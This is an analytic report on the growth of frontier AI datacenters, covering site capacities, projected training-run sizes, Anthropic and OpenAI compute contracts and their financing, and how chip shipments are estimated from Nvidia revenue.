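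Sources differ on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites a ranking that combines neighboring campuses and puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first. But those clusters also run ordinary cloud services. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, Google's three sites in and around Omaha had a combined capacity of about 380,000 H100-equivalents, well below that of the largest single site.

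### The record for the largest site

The largest AI datacenter in September 2024 was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
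| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.11 million |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.48 million |

The seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year, comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted to the record up to June 2026. Its list included Prometheus as the largest site in February and again in May, but the infrared video has since contradicted this. The change hardly affects the trend, because New Carlisle was nearly as large on both dates. A bigger problem is that the line is fitted to only ten points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The November figure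 supports the central estimate, since doubling every seven months from 100,000 in September 2024 would give about 1.45 million by then.

The record for power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that it had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing by 2.3 gives growth of about 1.4-fold a year in computing per watt, which matches the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips. Computing per watt still varies a great deal between sites, though. In Epoch AI's ranking by power from early November, New Carlisle came first with 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Yet New Carlisle had only 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, fewer than Colossus 2, because its Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips do about two-thirds as much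 computing per watt as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

### The next sites and the slower growth they imply

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no datacenter much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Meta's Hyperion was to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and a site that the datacenter company QTS was developing in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was to reach nearly as many by November 2027.

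Epoch AI has since changed both projections. At the end of October, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, after replacing some of the projected Rubin chips with an older model. A month later, it delayed its projection for Hyperion. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects nothing at the site until the end of 2028, then 2.8 million, and 5.2 million at the end of 2029. The delay is due to power rather than construction. Epoch AI now ties the buildings' opening to gas power plants, and the local utility expects two of these, totaling 1,508 MW, by the end of 2028 and another in 2029. Three of the nine buildings were complete by September 2026 and several others were nearly complete. Some buildings might open earlier on other power.

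Fairwater Wisconsin is now the largest site planned for early 2028. Epoch AI expects it to have 4.5 million H100-equivalents that May.

| Projection | Date | H100-equivalents | Growth a year from Colossus 2 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, as projected in June 2026 | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.3× |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2.2× |
| Stargate Shackelford | November 2028 | 3.6 million | 1.6× |
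| Hyperion, first stage | December 2028 | 2.8 million | 1.4× |
| Hyperion, complete | December 2029 | 5.2 million | 1.5× |

Even with the earlier date for Hyperion, the record would have doubled about every ten months, compared with every seven before. If Fairwater opens on time, the record will grow 2.2-fold a year until May 2028. The old trend would have led to a site of about 8 million by then. Colossus 2, the starting point, is almost exactly on the old trend, so the slowdown isn't due to an unusually large starting point.

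Fairwater's date is uncertain. In May 2026, Microsoft was still grading the land for nine of the eleven buildings, and Epoch AI estimated the date by adding an average build time of two years. If Fairwater is delayed by six months or more, Shackelford and another Stargate site in New Mexico could open at about the same time, and growth to late 2028 would be well under twofold a year.

The figure for the end of 2029 is more of a minimum than a forecast. Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction has started, so its database contains little information about sites that will open more than two or three years from now, and companies still have time to start a larger one. Surprises are less likely for 2028. In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the known candidates and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its existing trend.

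At 2.2-fold a year, the largest site would take nearly nine years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 5.8 years at the old rate.

### What a single site could train

Suppose that Meta used all of Hyperion, at the 3.7 million H100-equivalents projected in June, to train one model for three months in FP8. At 40% utilization, the run would use

3.7 million × 2e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 2.3e28 FLOP

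This is about 1,100 times GPT-4's training compute, but only 47 times Grok 4's and 18 times the outside estimate for the largest models of 2026. The next table repeats the calculation for other sites and the newer projections.

| Site, used entirely for one three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of largest 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 9.3e27 | 440 | 19 | 7 |
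| Hyperion, end of 2028 | 1.8e28 | 850 | 36 | 14 |
| Hyperion, as projected in June 2026 | 2.3e28 | 1,100 | 47 | 18 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | 2.9e28 | 1,400 | 57 | 22 |
| Hyperion, end of 2029 | 3.3e28 | 1,600 | 66 | 25 |

A single site could therefore reach the GPT-4 target, probably in 2028. A nine-month run would triple every figure in the table, but the completed Hyperion would still provide only about 200 times Grok 4's compute and 76 times that of the 2026 models.

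These are also upper limits for each site, because owners have other uses for their chips. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. One training run can still use much of a site. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site had 255,000 H100-equivalents until late May 2026 and 509,000 from then until September, so the run used between half of the site and nearly all of it, depending on when OpenAI trained the model.

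A developer could also raise the limits by combining sites. Microsoft has built its Fairwater datacenters to work together, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as directly connected.

### OpenAI's seven Stargate sites

Stargate is the largest group of sites meant for one developer. In April 2026, Epoch AI found some activity at all seven of its American sites, which together are planned to have more than 9 GW of facility power. The table has more recent figures for Abilene and Shackelford.

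| Site | Planned facility power | Planned H100-equivalents | Construction began | Projected completion | Operational at latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 1.0 million | Spring 2024 | Complete, by estimate | 1.2 GW (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 3.6 million | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 | None (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 4.6 million | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | None (April 2026) |
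| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2.5 million | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 | None (April 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 2.6 million | Early 2026 | Late 2028 | None (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 2.9 million | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | None (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Under 0.3 million | Late 2025 | Unknown | None (April 2026) |

Only an eighth of the planned power is therefore known to be operational, all of it at Abilene, and part of that figure is inferred. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that those two opened around November 1, because one of them looked in March much as an earlier building had seven months before it opened.

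The other sites were at different stages in April. Builders had put up steel frames and some roofing in Shackelford and Milam counties, and were laying foundations in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. At Lordstown they had cleared some land, but Epoch AI saw no large datacenter under construction. The site is mainly a factory for servers, and the town has since banned future datacenters.

Dates at the early sites have already moved. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the first Shackelford building would be running by January 2027. A month later, it changed the estimate to August 2027, based on the February 2027 construction deadline in a state filing plus six months to install and test the equipment.

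OpenAI also dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then joined with the site's builder, Crusoe, to develop the adjacent 900 MW. In June, Epoch AI expected this expansion to hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. The cancellation therefore reduced the total being built by little or nothing, but it split what would have been one very large OpenAI site between two companies.

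If everything opens as planned, the seven sites will have about 17.5 million H100-equivalents. A three-month training run on all of them would use about 1.1e29 FLOP, which is 220 times Grok 4's compute and 85 times the estimate for 2026. OpenAI would need much more than Stargate's American sites to reach a thousand times either figure, even if it could train across all of them at full efficiency and stopped using them to serve users.

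### Build times and how well the forecasts have held up

Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible land clearing until a site's facility power reaches 1 GW. In November 2025 the times ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, but most were still projections. By late 2026, three large sites had apparently reached 1 GW. Colossus 2 took about 1.3 years, New Carlisle 2.1 and Abilene 2.4. Epoch AI now gives 2.1 years as the typical figure. Colossus 2 had a head start because SpaceXAI began with an existing building and brought in its own gas turbines.

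These times can be used to check the dates Epoch AI published when it opened the database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists five sites as likely to reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The next table uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building for Abilene and, for the other sites, IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual factors of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
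|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026, two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026, four months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | Not reached, at 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached, at 0.8 to 0.9 GW |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026, four months late |

None of the five was early. If the errors were random, at least one or two should have been, so Epoch AI's dates seem to have been somewhat optimistic. The reasons differ between sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives that site 636 MW of IT power and projects no increase, so the original forecast apparently overestimated its size. At Prometheus, the tents were ready before the power plants. The outcomes are also Epoch AI's estimates and could be wrong by several months.

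The forecast for the year's largest site was much more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by November its estimate was 1.48 million.

Epoch AI wrote that Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin would each have the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete. Hyperion has none yet, and Fairwater has 446,000, or 9% of that number. The projected sizes are still close to it, at 5.2 million for Hyperion and 4.5 million for Fairwater.

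The forecast dates have been less accurate. Fairwater's first building opened in April 2026, one month later than forecast, but Epoch AI has moved its forecast for the site's completion from September 2027 to May 2028. Hyperion's first stage has slipped from January to December 2028. Microsoft has also changed Fairwater's design. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power from four buildings of around a gigawatt each, while the current plan has eleven buildings and a total of about 2.7 GW.

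Forecasts for sites that already had roofs and cooling equipment have been wrong by a few months, and forecasts for sites at an earlier stage by most of a year. Most of the capacity planned for 2028 was still at an early stage when Epoch AI last checked. A similar delay would push a single-site training run a thousand times the size of GPT-4's from 2028 into 2029.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's data includes no site on this scale in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. The largest site in the United States was that size in August 2024. A report by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November 2026. Using the newer figure for Colossus 2, the share is between 5% and 6%.

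Colossus 2 has about seven times as much power as Horinger but eighteen times as much computing capacity, because Horinger's Huawei Ascend chips do about 40% as much work per watt as the chips in Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to double its power by early 2028 but to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents, even with newer chips in one of the buildings. According to an unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

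The evidence for Horinger is thinner than for most American sites. Epoch AI used water vapor above the cooling towers, and the colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, to judge that buildings were running. It estimated the number of chips by multiplying the reported capacity by a local rack occupancy rate of about 76%. China has at least one larger site, Alibaba's datacenter at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's June data.

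By the same calculation as for Hyperion, a three-month run on all of Horinger would use about 5e26 FLOP, as much as Grok 4. If Huawei's chips had to train in 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed, the run would use half as much. A Chinese developer with a whole site like this could therefore roughly match the largest run of mid-2025. A run a thousand times larger on one site would need a datacenter about a thousand times the size of Horinger.

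## What companies have announced, contracted and financed

Contracts can show plans further ahead than satellite images, because a company can promise to pay for datacenters that nobody has started to build. But they vary widely in how binding they are. Some are only targets or letters of intent, some set a maximum that the buyer may never reach, and some oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

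### OpenAI's agreements

When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. It had secured more than that by the end of April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). However, only the Abilene site was operating. OpenAI's newer target is 30 GW by 2030, according to Carroll's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*.

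In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also announced agreements for 26 GW of chips: 10 GW from Nvidia, 6 GW from AMD, and 10 GW of OpenAI's own design from Broadcom. The Nvidia agreement was a letter of intent and the Broadcom agreement was a term sheet, which usually precede a binding contract. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the 10 GW came into use, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026, according to *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations*, from The Pulse by 42neurons. Enki AI's *AI Compute Financing, $35 B Apollo Deal for Anthropic* puts Nvidia's part of OpenAI's early 2026 funding at $30 billion.

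OpenAI's agreements with cloud providers are for finished computing capacity. The Pulse by 42neurons describes a five-year partnership with Oracle worth more than $300 billion, which includes 5.5 GW of datacenters. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it had to disclose its major contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it in November. The latest total is $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

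Press reports based on the October version gave much lower totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted up to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reached $750 billion by including chip leases. The November figures also cover agreements that Anthropic signed after September.

Minimum payments to the three largest cloud providers make up less than a third of the total. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, and it can cancel only the parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

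About $213.8 billion, or 24%, is much less certain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this part either can be terminated or depends on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain part is due before October 2027, so the doubt is mostly about capacity for 2028 and later.

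The table also lists gigawatts where the companies have given them. The figures for Amazon and Google's TPU chips come from InterCapital, and the AMD figure comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

| Buyer and supplier | Size | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nvidia | 10 GW | From late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| OpenAI, AMD | 6 GW | From late 2026 | Agreement in stages, the first for 1 GW |
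| OpenAI, Broadcom | 10 GW | Late 2026 to 2029 | Term sheet |
| OpenAI, Oracle | 5.5 GW, over $300 billion | Five years | Contract |
| OpenAI, Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Purchase commitment |
| Anthropic, Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Binding minimum |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | 2027 to 2031 | Supply agreement |
| Anthropic, Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | Binding minimum, but the 5 GW is a maximum |
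| Anthropic, Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Binding for capacity that Microsoft delivers |
| Anthropic, SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic, AMD | Up to 2 GW | Not disclosed | Maximum, subject to price and financing |

Several of these agreements grew during 2026. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week between two versions of the filing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

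### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta builds datacenters mainly for its own use, so its plans appear more as statements of intent than as contracts with suppliers. Quartz (2026) quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as planning "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time." The firmest of these plans is Hyperion, which Meta designed for 5 GW, with a first phase of 2 GW by 2030.

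SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, now supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. According to SpaceX's May securities filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 and had just agreed to rent Anthropic capacity there and at Colossus 1 for $1.25 billion a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. Further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October.

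Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Either company can give notice of termination on the first of their two agreements from January 2027 and on the second from March. SpaceXAI could therefore take the chips back for a larger training run of its own, and Anthropic would have to replace them with chips from other contracts, most of which start later.

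### How the same gigawatt gets counted several times

Adding up announcements would greatly overstate what companies plan to build. OpenAI's 26 GW of chips, its 5.5 GW with Oracle and its 30 GW target for 2030 overlap, since the chips have to go into datacenters.

Several companies can count the same capacity, as in a project that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the contracts. Anthropic is leasing more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which use chips designed by Google and supplied by Broadcom. A separate company owns the machines. They will go into five datacenters with 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack is renting from developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher. This capacity could appear in Anthropic's plans, Broadcom's orders, Fluidstack's capacity and the developers' construction programs, and adding the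 four together would give well over 4 GW.

Financial totals overlap in the same way. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19% of the $578 billion of signed business that Amazon's cloud division reported in September. Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started by June, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), and the assets behind them are on other companies' balance sheets. To avoid double counting, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns chips to the developer that uses them, so chips that Google rents to Anthropic count for Anthropic, not Google DeepMind.

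Even a correct total is a poor guide to the size of one training run, because developers also need their chips for inference and experiments. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed only about a tenth of OpenAI's estimated capacity. Research may currently use more capacity than serving customers does. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research. The $9.7 billion is probably the company's whole computing bill, since the bill for the second quarter alone was $5.6 billion, but serving customers would still account for only a quarter of it.

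That share will probably have to rise. Anthropic expects to pay for its contracts out of revenue, which it earns by running models for customers, so it can afford the new capacity only if most of it is used for inference.

### How many proposed datacenters get built

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 projects of more than 100 MW that companies have announced since 2021. The proposals from 2025 add up to 181 GW, twice the total for 2024. AI datacenters make up 58% of that power.

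Many of these projects will never open. Of those announced between 2021 and 2024, 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled by the start of 2026, and companies had canceled another 3%. Only 12% had any part running. Uptime Institute expects companies to complete half of the proposed projects, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it assumes a quarter of the planned power will come into use. That estimate may be slightly low, because a datacenter that falls short of its planned power still uses some of it.

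If a quarter of the AI capacity proposed in 2025 comes into use, it will total about 26 GW, spread across many owners worldwide. Much of the proposed capacity is in a few large projects that need their own power plants. The seven largest campuses account for 45 GW, including 11 GW at a site in Amarillo, Texas, whose planned energy sources include nuclear reactors.

Size estimates for a single site can also differ. Uptime Institute lists Hyperion at 7 GW, not 5. It lists a campus in Abu Dhabi at 5 GW, and Converge Digest, which publishes Carroll's tracker, attributes 1 GW of that to OpenAI's Stargate project.

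### What the firmest plans could train

As of October 2026, Anthropic had contracted about 15 GW of computing capacity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) matches 5.9 to 9.6 GW of this to specific sites. The next table converts these and other plans to H100-equivalents at the earlier ratio of 2.1 million per gigawatt of facility power, except for the Stargate row, which uses Epoch AI's projections for each site. The last two columns assume that the developer uses all the capacity in the row for one three-month training run.

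| Plan | How firm | Power | H100-equivalents | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of largest 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at known sites | Contracted | 5.9–9.6 GW | 12–20 million | 155–250 | 60–98 |
| Stargate's seven American sites | Mostly under construction | Over 9 GW | 17.5 million | 220 | 85 |
| Anthropic, all contracts | Contracted, partly conditional | 15 GW | 32 million | 400 | 150 |
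| A quarter of the AI capacity proposed in 2025 | Expected by Uptime Institute | 26 GW | 55 million | 690 | 270 |
| OpenAI in 2030 | Target | 30 GW | 63 million | 790 | 310 |

Every plan in the table far exceeds the 1.5 GW needed for a training run a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, but none is enough for a run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's, even if the company used all its chips. If Anthropic used a tenth of its 15 GW for one run, it would have just enough to reach the GPT-4 target, which is only about 40 times Grok 4's training compute.

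The conversion could be too low for Anthropic if its 15 GW refers to IT power, because the facilities would then draw 18 to 21 GW and hold more chips than the table shows. It could also be too high, because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's less efficient Trainium chips.

Parekh (2026), citing The Information, puts Anthropic's capacity under its contracts at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Power would rise 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year in energy efficiency, computing capacity would grow about 2.4-fold a year between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic can still sign more contracts for 2028, so actual growth may be faster.

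### What 38 or 98 gigawatts would cost

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI datacenter costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Server power leaves out the switches that connect the servers, and all the cooling. Adding 14% for other computing equipment, as at Colossus 2, and then multiplying by Epoch AI's typical factor of 1.3 for the rest of the facility gives 1.48 GW of facility power for each gigawatt of server power. The targets for Grok 4 and the largest 2026 models would therefore cost:

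38 GW ÷ 1.48 × $44 billion per GW ≈ $1.1 trillion

98 GW ÷ 1.48 × $44 billion per GW ≈ $2.9 trillion

This works out at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the same figure Epoch AI gives. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) estimates that the planned Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, would cost $32.5 billion for 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or $13,000 each. At that price, the 80 million and 206 million H100-equivalents needed for the two targets would cost $1.0 trillion and $2.7 trillion. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At $50 billion, the two targets would cost $1.9 trillion and $4.9 trillion.

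A developer wouldn't have to pay all of this for one training run, because the chips last for years and can do other work afterwards. In a newer model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. At that rate, three months would cost about $62 billion for 38 GW of facility power and about $160 billion for 98 GW. If the servers became obsolete after three years, the annual cost would rise to about $13 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the runs would cost about 50% more. A developer that rented the capacity would also pay the owner's profit. Somebody would need to use the chips for the rest of the year, since these figures cover only three months.

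### Where the money comes from

Most of the construction money comes from hyperscalers, the giant companies that run cloud or other online services from their own datacenters. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, up 84% from 2024, according to Quartz. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). If the hyperscalers spent that much every year only on AI datacenters, they could pay for 38 GW in about a year and a half and 98 GW in four years.

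They are running out of spare cash to do so. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From mid-2023 to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion of operating cash flow left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, The Next Web reports.

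All five companies were still profitable, and investors were willing to give them more money. By June 2026, they had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). With outside money, the companies can spend more than their cash flow for some years, but investors will expect the datacenters to earn that money back.

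### How Anthropic financed a gigawatt before it had the revenue

Anthropic announced the $50 billion TPU and Fluidstack project when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI uses the project to test whether financing will hold back growth in computing.

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group that committed $34.5 billion to a new company, which buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The new company is the borrower, and it repays the debt from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.

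The other $4.5 billion of debt has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Part of that difference exists because the guaranteed lenders are repaid first, so Broadcom's guarantee lowers the rate by less than 2.75 percentage points.

Developers raised another $15.2 billion of debt for the five datacenters before construction. Fluidstack's rent repays the debt, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults. Lenders still charged 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, one of the five. Epoch AI thinks they were allowing for construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

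Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors lent nearly $50 billion against a young company's future payments, though most of the lending depended on guarantees from two richer suppliers. This is good evidence that projects of about a gigawatt can be financed, but weaker evidence for much larger ones, because the suppliers would have to guarantee far more debt.

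### Whether financing will limit growth

Anthropic warns in its filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing and may delay, reduce or reprice capacity if they can't get it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies whose revenue depends on AI datacenters. Musk has a commercial interest in the matter, since SpaceX competes with those companies to rent capacity to Anthropic.

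Some of Anthropic's suppliers are lending it money. Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion to help pay for chips. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At 9%, the amount owed would double in about eight years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, so that money could become unavailable when Anthropic most needs it.

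Kahn points out that Anthropic has promised suppliers years of fixed payments, while most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would owe the same payments even if demand fell or competition forced prices down. A small example came in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at higher prices than in its long-term contracts. This helped turn a profit into an operating loss of $567 million.

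Revenue, however, has grown even faster than the bills. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it received any money from its share sale, according to Sean. That would cover almost two years of payments at the first year's level. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth.

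The outcome therefore depends on how quickly growth slows. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that revenue over the following year would be $81.7 billion if the slowdown continues and $193.6 billion if growth stays at the third quarter's pace. The $70.7 billion due that year would take 87% of revenue in the first case and 37% in the second. Anthropic could meet its contracts in either case with the cash it holds, but it would have much less reason to sign larger ones if the slowdown continues.

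After that, the remaining commitments average about $117 billion a year to the end of 2030. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. At that share, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover these commitments, three times its recent rate. That increase is modest by its recent standards, so its existing contracts look affordable unless demand weakens badly.

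Existing contracts imply slower growth than in recent years. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in computing spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and the payments due over the next year imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year from that level. To keep growing about fourfold a year, Anthropic would need to add a lot of capacity at short notice and at the higher prices that contributed to its loss.

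A training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would need 38 GW. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to expand the financing arrangement they used for Anthropic to more than 20 GW by 2028, about half that amount, spread across several developers. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone for this expansion would cost almost $700 billion. Epoch AI argues that leading developers have been able to grow quickly partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of those chips, growing at the same rate would require the whole industry to build faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

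## What chip shipments say about supply

The new datacenters will be useful for training only if there are enough chips to fill them. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and several of them report their revenue every quarter. Analysts can therefore estimate the world's total supply without finding the datacenters, then work out how much of it one training run could get.

### How analysts turn revenue into chips

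Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company but rarely publishes how many. It reports its revenue from datacenter computing hardware, and its executives usually indicate how much of that revenue came from each chip model. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each model by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips of that model Nvidia sold.

For the year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue. About $2 billion came from software and cloud services, about $13 billion from the H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, and $11 billion from the first Blackwell chips. Almost all the rest came from the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. At Epoch AI's average price of $28,200, Nvidia sold

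($102.3 billion − $2 billion − $13 billion − $11 billion) ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.7 million chips

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to nearly the same number. The price is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from press reports and analysts who disagree. Epoch AI's range of $25,000 to $32,000 would give between 2.4 million and 3.1 million chips.

Nvidia has published one count that can be used to test the method. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and 6 million Blackwells, not counting sales to China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its overestimate of Hoppers partly offsets its underestimate of Blackwells, so Nvidia's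 count implies only about 8% more computing power than the model's.

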